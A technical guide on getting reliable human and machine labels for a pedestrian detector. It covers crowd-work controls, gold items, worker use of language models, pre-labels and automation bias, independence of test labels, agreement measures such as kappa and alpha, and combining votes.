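*Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a crowd on B-lines, bright streaks in an ultrasound image that indicate congestion in the lungs. Users of a phone app competed for small cash prizes by labelling six-second clips as having no B-lines, separate B-lines or merging B-lines. Six experts labelled the same test clips, and their majority vote was the reference standard.

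The crowd's combined label matched the standard on 87.9% of the 198 test clips. The experts averaged 85.0%, ranging from 77.2% to 90.9%, and the difference between their average and the crowd's score could be due to chance. But each expert's vote had helped to set the standard. When the researchers compared each expert with a standard set by the other five, the experts' average fell to 80.8% and the crowd's was 87.4%, a difference too large to be due to chance.

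The study compared a group with individuals, so it doesn't show that an average app user reads ultrasound as well as a specialist. It also used only 34,363 of the 99,238 opinions, from the 114 users (out of 426) who had scored well enough, and 53% of those users reported medical experience. Some of the study's authors work for the company behind the app.

The prizes came to $1,100, or 46 cents for each of the 2,384 clips, excluding any platform fee. The contest ran for 138 hours. The experts needed about 15 seconds per clip, so one expert could have labelled all of them in about 10 hours. A crowd saves more when a project needs many opinions on each item or when specialists are unavailable.

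Simpler crowd arrangements give weaker results. In *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, Mechanical Turk workers classified photographs of the retina after a short exercise. Measured against expert labels, their sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes they labelled as diseased) was 87%, and their specificity (the share of healthy eyes they labelled as healthy) was 71%. If 100 of 1,000 eyes were diseased, one answer per eye at these rates would correctly label 87 eyes as diseased and wrongly label 261 healthy eyes as diseased.

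Crowds are best suited to findings that are visible in the image and that people can learn in a few hours. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* mentions students who, after three hours of training, recognised malaria-infected blood cells about as accurately as experts, but it warns that crowds may be less useful for more complex tasks. Feedback will not help crowds make a diagnosis that depends on the patient's history.

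### Controls on crowd work

Most of what made the lung crowd accurate was the selection and training around it. A supplier that uses a crowd for the pedestrian detector could set up its controls in this order:

1. Applicants take a qualification test with images from the guideline's casebook, including some that nearly fit a rule but don't. A good rating on the platform is no substitute, since the surgical spam came from workers with 98% acceptance rates.
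2. Those who pass practise on images with trusted labels and see the right answer after each attempt. The lung app chose its feedback clips so that all three classes came up equally often. In the original training clips, someone who always answered "no B-lines" would have been right 58% of the time.
3. The supplier mixes gold items into the real work. They must look like the other images, and the supplier should replace them regularly, because workers can recognise them and tell each other the answers.
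4. Some ordinary images come back days later. On a yes-or-no question, a labeller who makes random errors on 5% of items will contradict an earlier answer on 9.5% of the repeats, and one who errs on 20% will do so on 32%. Repeats need no trusted label, but someone who always leaves out wheelchair users will be perfectly consistent.
5. The tool flags impossibly fast work and limits daily hours. Rädsch and colleagues give 17 seconds as an example of a time too short for reading the instructions and labelling several images. Spammers can simply wait, so an engineer also looked at every image. For hours, the supplier can check when in a shift accuracy on gold items starts to fall.
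6. Workers know in advance what they will earn and when the supplier can refuse payment. Refusal should be limited to clear spam, because honest workers will sometimes fail a gold item, and the gold label itself may be wrong.
7. The supplier retrains or removes workers who keep failing and has someone else redo their recent items. In the lung study, the app ignored a user's opinions while the user's score was too low, and counted new ones again if it recovered.

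### How many gold items are enough

Suppose the supplier wants to keep labellers who are right on 95% of items and turn away those who are right on 80%. If a labeller's error rate is *e*, the chance of at most *c* errors on *n* gold items is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *e*^*k* × (1 − *e*)^(*n* − *k*) for *k* from 0 to *c*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. With a pass mark of 90%, this gives:

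| Gold items | Correct answers needed | Chance that the 95% labeller fails | Chance that the 80% labeller passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8.6% | 37.6% |
| 20 | 18 | 7.5% | 20.6% |
| 50 | 45 | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 90 | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Ten items are clearly too few. Fifty is the smallest number that keeps both risks below 5%.

If one box in 20 is gold, a labeller has to draw 1,000 boxes to reach 50 gold ones. At 44 seconds a box, that takes about 12 hours, and a labeller who is right 80% of the time will get about 190 of the other 950 boxes wrong. If one box in four is gold at the start, the supplier can judge the labeller after 200 boxes, with about 30 errors among the other 150.

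A 95% labeller who takes the 50-item test 20 times has a 54% chance of failing at least once, so removing people after a single failure would eventually remove most of the supplier's good labellers. It is better to retrain anyone who fails and test them again with 50 new items. If retraining has no effect, a 95% labeller has about a 0.1% chance of failing both tests, and an 80% labeller has about a 91% chance.

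The lung study also used the last 50 scored items, but its cut-off was 80%. Someone whose true accuracy was exactly 80% would pass about 58% of the time. The researchers could accept this because they combined several people's opinions, and seven filtered opinions per clip gave nearly the best result. A carmaker that relies on one labeller per image needs a higher cut-off.

As in the pilot, the supplier should take about half of the gold items from the hazard analysis and score those separately. Even then, gold items can identify only weak labellers. Someone who misses 2% of people, ten times the limit for the test set, has a 36% chance of a perfect score on 50 gold items.

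### Pay and working conditions

The evidence is mixed on whether paying labellers for accuracy improves it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 crowd workers checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions taken from company reports. Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of the basic £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or the workers may already have been doing their best. The earlier research that the study reviews has conflicting results on bonuses and shows no consistent improvement from higher fixed pay.

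How the supplier pays labellers probably matters too. Paying a fixed price per image gives them a reason to leave out people who are hard to label, which is the most dangerous error for this detector. Paying per box encourages them to add doubtful boxes. Hourly pay avoids both incentives, but detecting labellers who do very little then requires gold items and output records.

Rädsch and colleagues say poor working conditions are widespread in this industry, and they checked conditions at the four companies before hiring them. A client can inspect a company's office more easily than the homes of thousands of crowd workers, but not every company treats its staff well. The experiment doesn't show that better conditions caused the companies' better labels, since the companies also differed from the crowd in training and supervision. The carmaker should pay labellers fairly even if that doesn't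 improve the labels. It would also benefit if trained labellers stayed longer, because each replacement has to learn the casebook.

Data is also easier to protect when labellers work in an office. A company can keep street images, which show faces and number plates, on its own computers, whereas a crowd platform shows them to strangers. The lung researchers removed patients' identities before putting any clips on the app.

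### Workers who use language models

A client that pays for human judgement may receive a language model's output instead. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that Mechanical Turk workers had used language models for 33% to 46% of the summaries they wrote in a test. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at about a third on Prolific, a platform designed for researchers.

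The newest measurements of suspected model use differ widely between Prolific and Mechanical Turk. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting during a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025. It flagged people who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted at least as often as there were open questions, or who admitted using a model. That was 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, although both groups had approval rates above 98%. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% also came from closely related internet addresses, so some apparently separate workers may have been one person or a coordinated group. The researchers could not tell for certain who had used a model.

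Countermeasures had mixed results:

- When the survey asked Prolific users not to use AI, the number flagged fell from four out of 50 to none, too small a change to prove much.
- Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the estimated use to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were then of low quality, such as "yes" in answer to an open question.
- A minimum time would not have helped, because the people flagged took longer than the others, with a median of about 10 minutes against six.
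- Simple open questions were more useful. Asked for the shape of a red ball, suspected model users tended to write "sphere" and the others "round".

Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, asking directly about AI use and including questions aimed at AI. In their trials, browser agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer, but a supplier can't count on that.

All these figures come from surveys and writing tasks. Workers drawing boxes have fewer chances to paste in a model's output, but they can easily give a model an image and ask whether it shows a cyclist. The supplier should record mouse movements in its labelling tool and let workers declare AI help without losing pay. An undeclared machine label is worse than a declared one because nobody knows which model made it or whether that model is related to the detector under test.

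### Pre-labels, automatic labels and offline labels

A pre-label is a model's draft that a person accepts or corrects, while a fully automatic label enters the dataset without human review. Programs can make either kind offline, after the drive, when they can use later frames, other sensors and much more computing time than a moving car has.

Pre-labels can save a lot of work. *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026) reports a 78% time saving on microscope images of materials, and Ng and colleagues cut manual labelling of hazard photographs by more than 65%. But the pre-labels in the first study were weakest on rare classes and along boundaries, where the carmaker's tightest limits apply.

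Fully automatic labels can cost far less than human ones. Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, used three general models that find objects named in a text prompt. They estimated that labelling four public datasets with 3.4 million objects would cost $1.18 in computing, compared with $124,093 from a cheap annotation service. They scored the labels against human ones by F1, which combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of objects found and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The best model scored 0.785 on simple web photographs and 0.499 on BDD, a dataset of driving images.

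The BDD results are worst for people on bicycles and motorcycles. Some of the models never labelled anything as a "rider". A small detector trained on human labels had an average precision of 0.313 for riders, while the best one trained on automatic labels reached 0.044. The gap was much smaller for people on foot, at 0.511 against 0.427. Griffin and colleagues suggest that a more descriptive prompt might help, and newer models may do better. The researchers, who work for Voxel51, a company that sells software for managing such data, describe automatic labels as a viable alternative to human ones. That is reasonable for everyday objects, but a carmaker that relied on automatic labels for cyclists would repeat the wheelchair mistake.

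They also advise against keeping only a model's high-confidence boxes. In every comparison they tabulated, the strictest of three confidence thresholds gave the most accurate boxes, but the detectors trained on them performed worst because too many objects had no box.

Some recent systems use models to check labels as well as draft them. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built a dataset of outlined objects. One model proposed outlines for a phrase such as "striped cat". At first, people checked whether each outline was good and whether any striped cat was missing. Meta then trained a language model on their decisions, and it became nearly as accurate at these checks as they were. This roughly doubled the output, and people concentrated on correcting the failures. For the test data, Meta still collected labels from three human experts.

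Offline labelling can improve on what a person sees in one frame. In *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information*, Chen, Khaitan and Djuric (2026) of the self-driving company Aurora gave five models up to 10 images of a vehicle from different moments and asked for its make, model, generation and factory dimensions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 98.1% correctly, and its length estimates were off by 26 centimetres on average. When other objects hid much of the vehicle, the model's dimensions were sometimes better than the first human labels, which had used lidar. This method won't help the carmaker with pedestrians, because they have no factory dimensions.

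Later frames can also show where someone was while out of sight. *BeyondSight* (2026) generated positions for hidden objects in nuScenes, with an average error of 24 centimetres when the program could fill in a gap between two sightings and 56 centimetres when it had to extend a path beyond the last one. For pedestrians the average was 37 centimetres, but one in ten was off by at least 95 centimetres, almost the carmaker's whole 1-metre allowance. The error grew from 14 centimetres for objects hidden for up to two seconds to 1.11 metres for those hidden for four to six seconds. The carmaker doesn't box people who are completely hidden, but it could use such positions to tag scenes for its safety engineers.

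A model's labels are at least easy to trace if the supplier records the model version, prompt, confidence threshold and guideline version. Confidentiality depends on where the model runs. Aurora's researchers used models from outside cloud services, which requires sending the images to another company.

### People who accept wrong pre-labels

A person who checks pre-labels may miss errors they would never have made themselves, because they trust the machine's output too much. This tendency, called automation bias, varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

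Beck and colleagues wrote suggested emissions figures, put errors into some, and had workers check them. The workers believed that an AI had made the suggestions. They noticed 82% of the spelling errors and about 77% of the values copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required applying the definitions in the instructions. In the carmaker's project, the comparable error would be a neat box that ends at a cyclist's shoe instead of the ground.

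Some workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They accepted more wrong suggestions than the others, but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was about the same. That would be worse for the pedestrian detector, because an accepted omission can be a critical label error and an unnecessary correction usually isn't. People with a favourable view of AI also accepted more errors. Starting with three wrong suggestions didn't make workers more careful afterwards.

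The way a labelling tool displays its draft boxes can direct people's attention. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 120 people corrected a detector's boxes on driving images from KITTI. Without help, they mostly adjusted boxes that were already good and left the most uncertain ones alone. When the tool coloured uncertain edges red, they changed more of those boxes, worked 7% faster, and raised the average overlap with carefully redrawn boxes from 88.3% to 89.0%. The gain is small, and the method can't highlight people the detector missed, because they have no box to colour.

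Automation bias varies with both the labeller and the images. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of it when experts did a task from their own job than when crowd workers judged something they had no stake in. Penquitt and colleagues compared answers with and without a suggested class. The suggestion clearly swayed workers on some datasets but had little or no effect on KITTI.

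The carmaker can measure the effect in its own project by deliberately deleting or shifting some pre-labels, as a kind of gold item, and counting how many the labellers correct. Suppose the model misses 4% of people and the labellers add 70% of the missing boxes. Then 1.2% of people still have no box, which is within the 2% limit for training but six times the 0.2% limit for testing. To meet the test limit, the labellers would have to add 95% of the missing boxes.

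### What makes test labels independent

A model that labels test images may miss the same people as the detector being tested, and the test won't count those misses. If each misses 500 of 10,000 pedestrians, and 400 of those are missed by both, the test will show a miss rate of 1.1% for the detector instead of 5%.

The best measurements of shared errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. When the researchers used one model's answers as the truth, they overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider.

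A judging model tends to favour models trained on data from a related model, and the bias is larger when the relationship is closer. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that the bias averaged 19.3% when the data came from a model that had inherited the judge's preferences through training, 8.9% when it came from a model in the same series as the judge, and 2.8% when it came from a model in a different series. *CoEval* (2026) therefore excludes every judge from the same vendor as the model being tested.

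Using a model from a different vendor may not be enough to avoid shared errors, though. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors even when they came from different companies. Image models can also share training data. The three that Griffin and colleagues tested were all trained on the public dataset Objects365, and all three did badly on riders.

For the test set, the carmaker should therefore require four things:

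- No model may label test images for a detector that learned from its labels or started from the same trained parameters. The carmaker should also avoid models from the detector's own supplier.
- Labellers finish their own boxes before they see any output from the detector, which rules out using its detections as pre-labels.
- Labellers use the lidar data and later frames that the label target allows.
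- If a model has labelled any of the test images, people label a sample of them from scratch and count how often the model and the detector miss the same person.

The last requirement is a check on the other three. If the model and the detector each miss 5% of 10,000 people in the sample, about 25 shared misses would be expected if their errors were independent. If there are 200, the carmaker shouldn't use that model's labels to test the detector, whoever made the model.

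## Measuring agreement between labellers

When two people label the same images without seeing each other's answers, the supplier can compare the two sets of labels before anyone knows which is right. Suppose labellers A and B go through 1,000 street images and record whether each one shows a pedestrian:

| | B: pedestrian | B: no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| **A: pedestrian** | 20 | 15 |
| **A: no pedestrian** | 15 | 950 |

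Two labellers check 1,000 images for pedestrians and give the same answer for 970, so their percentage agreement is 97%. But in 950 of those 970 images, neither labeller marked a pedestrian. Each labeller marked a pedestrian in 35 images, and only 40 of these 70 marks match one from the other labeller, so their agreement on positives is 57%.

### Correcting for chance

Two labellers who nearly always answer "no pedestrian" will agree most of the time even if they never look at the images. Cohen's kappa allows for this. If *A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance,

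*κ* = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

To find *E*, the supplier assumes that each labeller answers at random but gives each answer at their usual rate. Each labeller answers "pedestrian" for 3.5% of the images, so *E* is 0.035² + 0.965², or 0.932, and kappa is 0.56.

Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for three or more labels per image. *A* is the share of label pairs that match, averaged over all images. If two of three people mark a pedestrian, one of the three pairs matches, so the image's share is one third. *E* is the sum of the squares of each class's share of all labels.

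Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Here "chance" means shuffling everyone's labels among the images. For two labellers, two classes and no missing labels, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a short formula for alpha, 1 − (*n* − 1) × *d* / (*n*₀ × *n*₁). In this formula, *n* is the total number of labels, *d* is the number of disputed images, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of labels in each class. For the example, alpha is 1 − 1,999 × 30 / (1,930 × 70), which is again 0.56.

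| Measure | Labellers | Labels | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two | Classes | A first look, next to the table of counts |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | Classes | Two radiologists who both read every scan |
| Fleiss' kappa | A fixed number per item | Classes | Three crowd answers for each image |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number, with gaps | Classes, ranks or measurements | A large team whose members share some of their images |

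Alpha can also account for how far apart two answers are. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people rated how newspaper articles portrayed a candidate's chances, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when answers one step apart counted as a smaller disagreement than answers further apart, and 0.48 when every difference counted the same. The carmaker could weight disagreements by distance in the same way for tags such as "slightly hidden" and "mostly hidden".

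Hayes and Krippendorff consider Cohen's kappa unsuitable for checking data. Kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each labeller uses each label, so a systematic disagreement can raise it. Suppose A and B agree on 350 images with a pedestrian and 350 without, and differ on 300. If A marks a pedestrian in 150 of those and B in the other 150, kappa and alpha are both 0.40. If A marks one in all 300 and B in none, alpha stays at 0.40 but kappa rises to 0.45, even though the labellers now seem to be following different rules. The objection is sound but hardly matters when pedestrians are rare. In the first example, kappa would have risen by only 0.003 if A had marked a pedestrian in all 30 disputed images and B in none.

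### The dispute over rare classes

Chance-corrected coefficients such as kappa depend on prevalence, the share of items that belong to the class. Suppose two labellers each mark 90% of the images that contain a pedestrian and wrongly mark 1% of the others, with independent errors. If half the images contain a pedestrian, the labellers agree on 90% of all images and kappa is 0.80. If only 2% do, agreement rises to 98% but kappa falls to 0.57, although the labellers' error rates are unchanged.

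Critics say that empty streets shouldn't lower a measure of labellers. One remedy is to fix the chance level at 1 divided by the number of classes, which raises the coefficient in the example from 0.56 to 0.94. According to Hayes and Krippendorff, researchers have reinvented the resulting coefficient, known as *S*, at least five times. They reject it because including classes that labellers seldom or never use inflates it. If the supplier added two unused classes to the form, *S* would rise from 0.94 to 0.96.

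One reason to accept the dependence is that the labels have to distinguish images with pedestrians from images without. If A marks one image in 1,000 and B marks none, they agree on 99.9% of the images, but kappa and alpha are both exactly 0. That seems fair, since they have never agreed on a pedestrian. For an emergency brake, this is the better argument. The carmaker still can't compare a kappa from ordinary driving with one from a set chosen for its many pedestrians, so it should ask for the table of counts and the agreement on positives as well. It should also ask for a margin of error, because with so few pedestrians the 95% interval around the 0.56 runs from about 0.40 to 0.71.

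Raw percentage agreement is still a common measure in safety work. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 90% agreement between the two engineers who reviewed each of 3,000 automotive hazard assessments. Some risk ratings are much more common than others, so the engineers could have reached 90% while often disagreeing on the rare, serious ones.

### Boxes and outlines

When labellers A and B draw boxes, the supplier first has to work out which of A's boxes match which of B's. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Testers use the same measure to decide whether a detection counts.

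An average IoU can hide objects that some labellers left out. For *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), five people outlined objects in the same 186 images, working from a list of 1,422 possible objects. Their average IoU was 90.3% over the 940 objects that all five outlined. They all left out another 295 and disagreed about whether to outline the remaining 187, which were 17% of the objects that at least one person outlined.

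Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, adapt alpha so that it covers missing objects too. Their method has four steps:

1. Calculate the IoU between each labeller's boxes and everyone else's, and discard pairs below a threshold.
2. Match the remaining boxes, starting with the best pair and preferring pairs of the same class.
3. Draw up a table with a row for each labeller and a column for each object. Someone who worked on the image but didn't mark the object gets the entry "no object", which counts as a disagreement. Someone who never had the image to label gets a blank, which doesn't count.
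4. Calculate alpha from the table for each image, and average the results.

The threshold matters most for small objects. If two boxes around a person 10 metres away are each 50 pixels wide and offset sideways by 4 pixels, their IoU is 0.85. At 40 metres the boxes are 12.5 pixels wide, and the same offset gives 0.52. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst therefore derive the threshold from the data. They compare overlaps between different labellers' labels on the same image with overlaps between labels from unrelated images, and set the threshold at the IoU that is equally likely in both cases. In LVIS, a public set of everyday photographs, the threshold was about 0.51 for large objects and 0.02 for small ones.

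For page layouts in historical documents, the average alpha was 0.91 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but 0.35 at 0.9. The labellers agreed on what was on the page but not on its exact boundaries. For lung nodules outlined by radiologists, alpha was 0.37.

The method works badly for a detector with a single class. Its table has no columns for places where nobody marked anything, so "no object" appears only in disagreements. If labellers A and B agree on nine people in an image and only A marks a tenth person, alpha is 0, the value for pure chance. If they differ on two or more people, it is negative. With two labellers and one class, the average over all images therefore mostly reflects the share of images without disagreement. In simulations by Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, the average score also rose as they added labellers, most steeply for the first few. Hayes and Krippendorff require a good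 measure not to depend on the number of labellers.

For boxes around people in the road, the carmaker would learn more from the share of boxes with a match from the other labeller, the average IoU of the matched boxes, and the average difference between their bottom edges. The first is calculated in the same way as the 57%. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst criticise measures of this type for ignoring chance agreement, but boxes placed at random in a street image would rarely match.

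### How contradictory labels limit a detector's score

If labellers contradict one another, no detector can match all of their labels. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) tried to find the highest score that the labels allow. They took 5,000 LVIS images that two people had labelled, treated one person's boxes as a detector's output, and scored them against the other's. The score was mean average precision, averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. People don't attach a confidence to each box, so they gave every box a confidence of 0.99. They swapped the two labellers' roles at random and repeated the calculation on 1,000 samples of 500 images.

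Labellers scored 65.1 out of 100 when measured against each other's labels, with a 95% interval from 62.6 to 67.5. Co-DETR, one of the best detectors at the time, scored 66.8 on the same images. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst conclude that the labels, not the models, now limit progress on this dataset.

Average precision doesn't work directly with three or more labellers, so for two other datasets they estimated it from alpha:

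| Dataset | Estimated limit | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| LVIS, everyday photographs (measured directly) | 62.6–67.5 | 66.8 |
| TexBiG, historical documents | 80.3–83.5 | 49.8 |
| VinDr-CXR, chest X-rays (at an IoU of 0.4 only) | 44.1–50.1 | 31.4 |

The estimates for TexBiG and VinDr-CXR are less certain because they rely on a straight line fitted partly to two relabelled datasets whose old and new labels followed different guidelines. This is one reason the researchers gave no limits for those two.

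"Upper bound" is also too strong a term. If two labellers each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and err independently, they agree with each other on 82%, but a perfect model agrees with each of them on 90%. A detector can also raise its score by ranking its boxes by confidence, which the people in this experiment couldn't do. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst themselves note that a model could exceed the limit by learning the habits of a dominant group of labellers.

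The comparison is still useful as a warning. If two detectors score about as well against the test labels as one labeller does against another, a gap of a point or two between the detectors may reflect labelling habits. In that case, the carmaker should improve the test labels before choosing a detector.

### Where 0.67 and 0.8 come from

Many teams look for an alpha of at least 0.67, or preferably 0.8. *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* (2019), an early application of alpha to object detection, describes 0.67 as a benchmark for good agreement and 0.8 as very good, and credits both to Hayes and Krippendorff. But in their newspaper example, Hayes and Krippendorff treat the minimum as dependent on the research problem. They calculate the risk that the true alpha is below each of six possible minimums from 0.5 to 0.9. That risk was about 1% for 0.7 and 95% for 0.8.

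The rule comes from Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis*, which recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. Content analysis is the systematic coding of newspapers, broadcasts and other material, where the usual harm from unreliable labels is a wrong finding. The tutorial *Inter-Coder Agreement* restates the advice as "Krippendorff's cut-off point".

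In a 1977 article, the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed a competing scale, which calls agreement above 0.6 "substantial" and above 0.8 "almost perfect". They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst have used both scales, so an alpha of 0.63 falls short of acceptable in their 2024 article but counts as substantial in their 2026 article.

These coefficients don't measure the risk of injury, because they count every disagreement between two classes equally. Suppose 300 of 1,000 images show a person, and in 10 of those the only person is a wheelchair user. If A marks all 300 and B marks all except those 10, alpha is 0.98. That is well above either threshold, although A and B disagree about every image in which the only person is a wheelchair user.

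When two labellers give different answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. In the first example, A and B differ on 3% of the images, so at least 1.5% of their labels are wrong. A high disagreement rate can therefore show that a batch fails the carmaker's limits, but a low one can't show that it meets them.

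### Labellers who agree and are wrong

Labellers who share a mistake, such as defining a pedestrian as "a person on foot", can reach a kappa of 1.00, and adding labellers with the same training doesn't reveal the mistake.

Agreement scores can cast doubt on a labeller who is right. "Vitality" is alpha for the whole group minus alpha without one labeller, and Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst interpret a negative value as a sign that the labeller is a source of noise or deviation. Suppose 35 of 1,000 images show a person, and in five of those the person is a wheelchair user. A and B mark only the other 30, while C, who has thought about the purpose of the brake, marks all 35. Alpha is 0.95 for all three labellers and 1.00 without C, so C's vitality is −0.05, while A and B each get +0.03. A manager who relied on this score would retrain C, the only labeller who marked the wheelchair users as people.

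The supplier should check any outlier against gold items or the reference standard before acting.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

As in the pilot, a disagreement can come from carelessness, an unclear rule or an image that doesn't show enough to decide. The supplier can separate these causes as follows:

1. Rotate the pairs. With only A and B, nobody can tell whose labels are unusual. Six labellers form 15 pairs, and if all five pairs that include one person agree poorly, that person stands out.
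2. Count disagreements by class, by labeller and by condition, such as darkness, distance and how much of the person is hidden. For each group, use the share of people that only one labeller marked, because prevalence affects kappa. Small groups need a look at every case.
3. Send the disputed images back to the same labellers a week later, mixed with others and without comment.
4. Ask senior reviewers to settle each dispute with the video and lidar recordings, and to write down which rule they used.

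| Cause | Typical pattern | When labellers see the image again | Senior reviewers | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One labeller, many classes, often late in a shift | The labeller corrects the mistake | Agree quickly | Training, shorter shifts |
| Unclear rule | One class, with labellers in stable camps | Everyone repeats the earlier answer | Can see what is there but argue about the wording | Revise the guideline |
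| Insufficient evidence | One condition, across labellers | Answers change in both directions | Remain unsure with all the recordings | Treat the item as ambiguous |

Suppose the supplier asks both labellers to label the 30 disputed images again. In 13, one labeller changes the answer and the reviewers agree with the correction. In 10, both labellers give the same answers as before, and eight of these images show people sitting on a kerb or a low wall. The other seven show dark shapes that the reviewers can't identify either. Retraining everyone would have resolved fewer than half of the disputes.

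The patterns can overlap. A labeller who has misread a rule will look careless in the counts but will repeat the mistake a week later. In the historical documents, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst found an alpha of 0.99 for page headers and 0.45 for equations, which suggests that "equation" was not clearly defined. They also found that two labellers had an alpha of 0.95 with each other, compared with 0.76 for a third, and suspected that the third had interpreted the task differently.

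With hundreds of labellers, a program can do some of this searching. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes annotator policy models, which infer each labeller's working rules from the labels alone. The study used labels that mark text as safe or unsafe. A language model first lists concepts, such as mentions of weapons, and a program records which ones occur in each text. A simple model then learns which concepts, or combinations of them, lead each labeller to answer "unsafe". Comparing two labellers' models shows which rules only one of them seems to follow.

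In a controlled test, Oesterling and colleagues had the same language model label texts twice, once told to treat weapons as safe and once told to treat drugs as safe, and their method recovered the difference. They then applied it to 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated. Some people had judged the whole conversation although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's replies, which calls for clearer instructions. Others rated a reply as unsafe if the chatbot merely changed the subject, a case the policy didn't settle. The method also found differences between demographic groups, which the researchers treat as differences in values, a separate cause of disagreement.

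The inferred rules are approximate. The article's summary reports accuracy above 80%, but on the main dataset accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% across the five language models used as labellers. In the worst case, the rules caught only 47% of the texts the labeller had marked unsafe. The method can find a misread instruction but not random lapses of attention, because it needs a consistent pattern.

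Nobody has yet shown that this method works for boxes on street images. To try it, the supplier would need to tag each person, for example as "seated", "in a wheelchair" or "partly behind a car", and predict which people a labeller leaves out. With a dozen tags and six labellers, a table of counts would probably show the same patterns. The models could be more useful when omissions depend on a combination of tags, for example when a labeller leaves out seated people only if a car hides their legs.

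## Combining several labels into one

Even when the supplier knows why its labellers disagree, it needs a single label for each item. The simplest way to get one is a majority vote. If three labellers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, all three are right on 72.9% of items (0.9³) and exactly two are right on another 24.3% (3 × 0.9² × 0.1). The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time.

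Shared errors reduce this gain. Suppose three labellers each get 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and 60 of those are dark images that all three get wrong. The majority label will be wrong on those 60 and on about five others, so its accuracy falls to 93.5%. If all three get the same 100 images wrong, the majority label is no more accurate than a single labeller's.

Voting can make labels worse. If 80% of the available labellers leave out wheelchair users, a single labeller has a 20% chance of boxing one, but a majority vote of three has only a 10.4% chance. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

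### How many independent votes a panel is worth

If the errors of *n* voters have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent votes. This number never exceeds 1/*r*, however large the panel is.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven model families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes, and the first five supplied 90% of that. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent voters. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Panels of human labellers, apparently also of nine, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

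Other panels of models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 model judges were worth only 2.6 independent votes, although the panel outperformed each of its members. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a supplier that wants another model's label should add a model from a new family before it adds a new prompt.

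### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote gives a careless labeller the same weight as a careful one. A supplier with enough gold items can measure each labeller's error rates and weight the votes accordingly. Dawid and Skene (1979), who had patient records in mind, showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate those rates when the right answers are unknown.

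Their method builds a confusion table for each labeller, which gives the probability of each answer for each true class. It works as follows:

1. Guess the true class of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate how common each class is and how often each labeller gives each answer.
3. For each item and each class, multiply the share of that class by the probability of every answer the item received. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1. They are now the probabilities of the classes.
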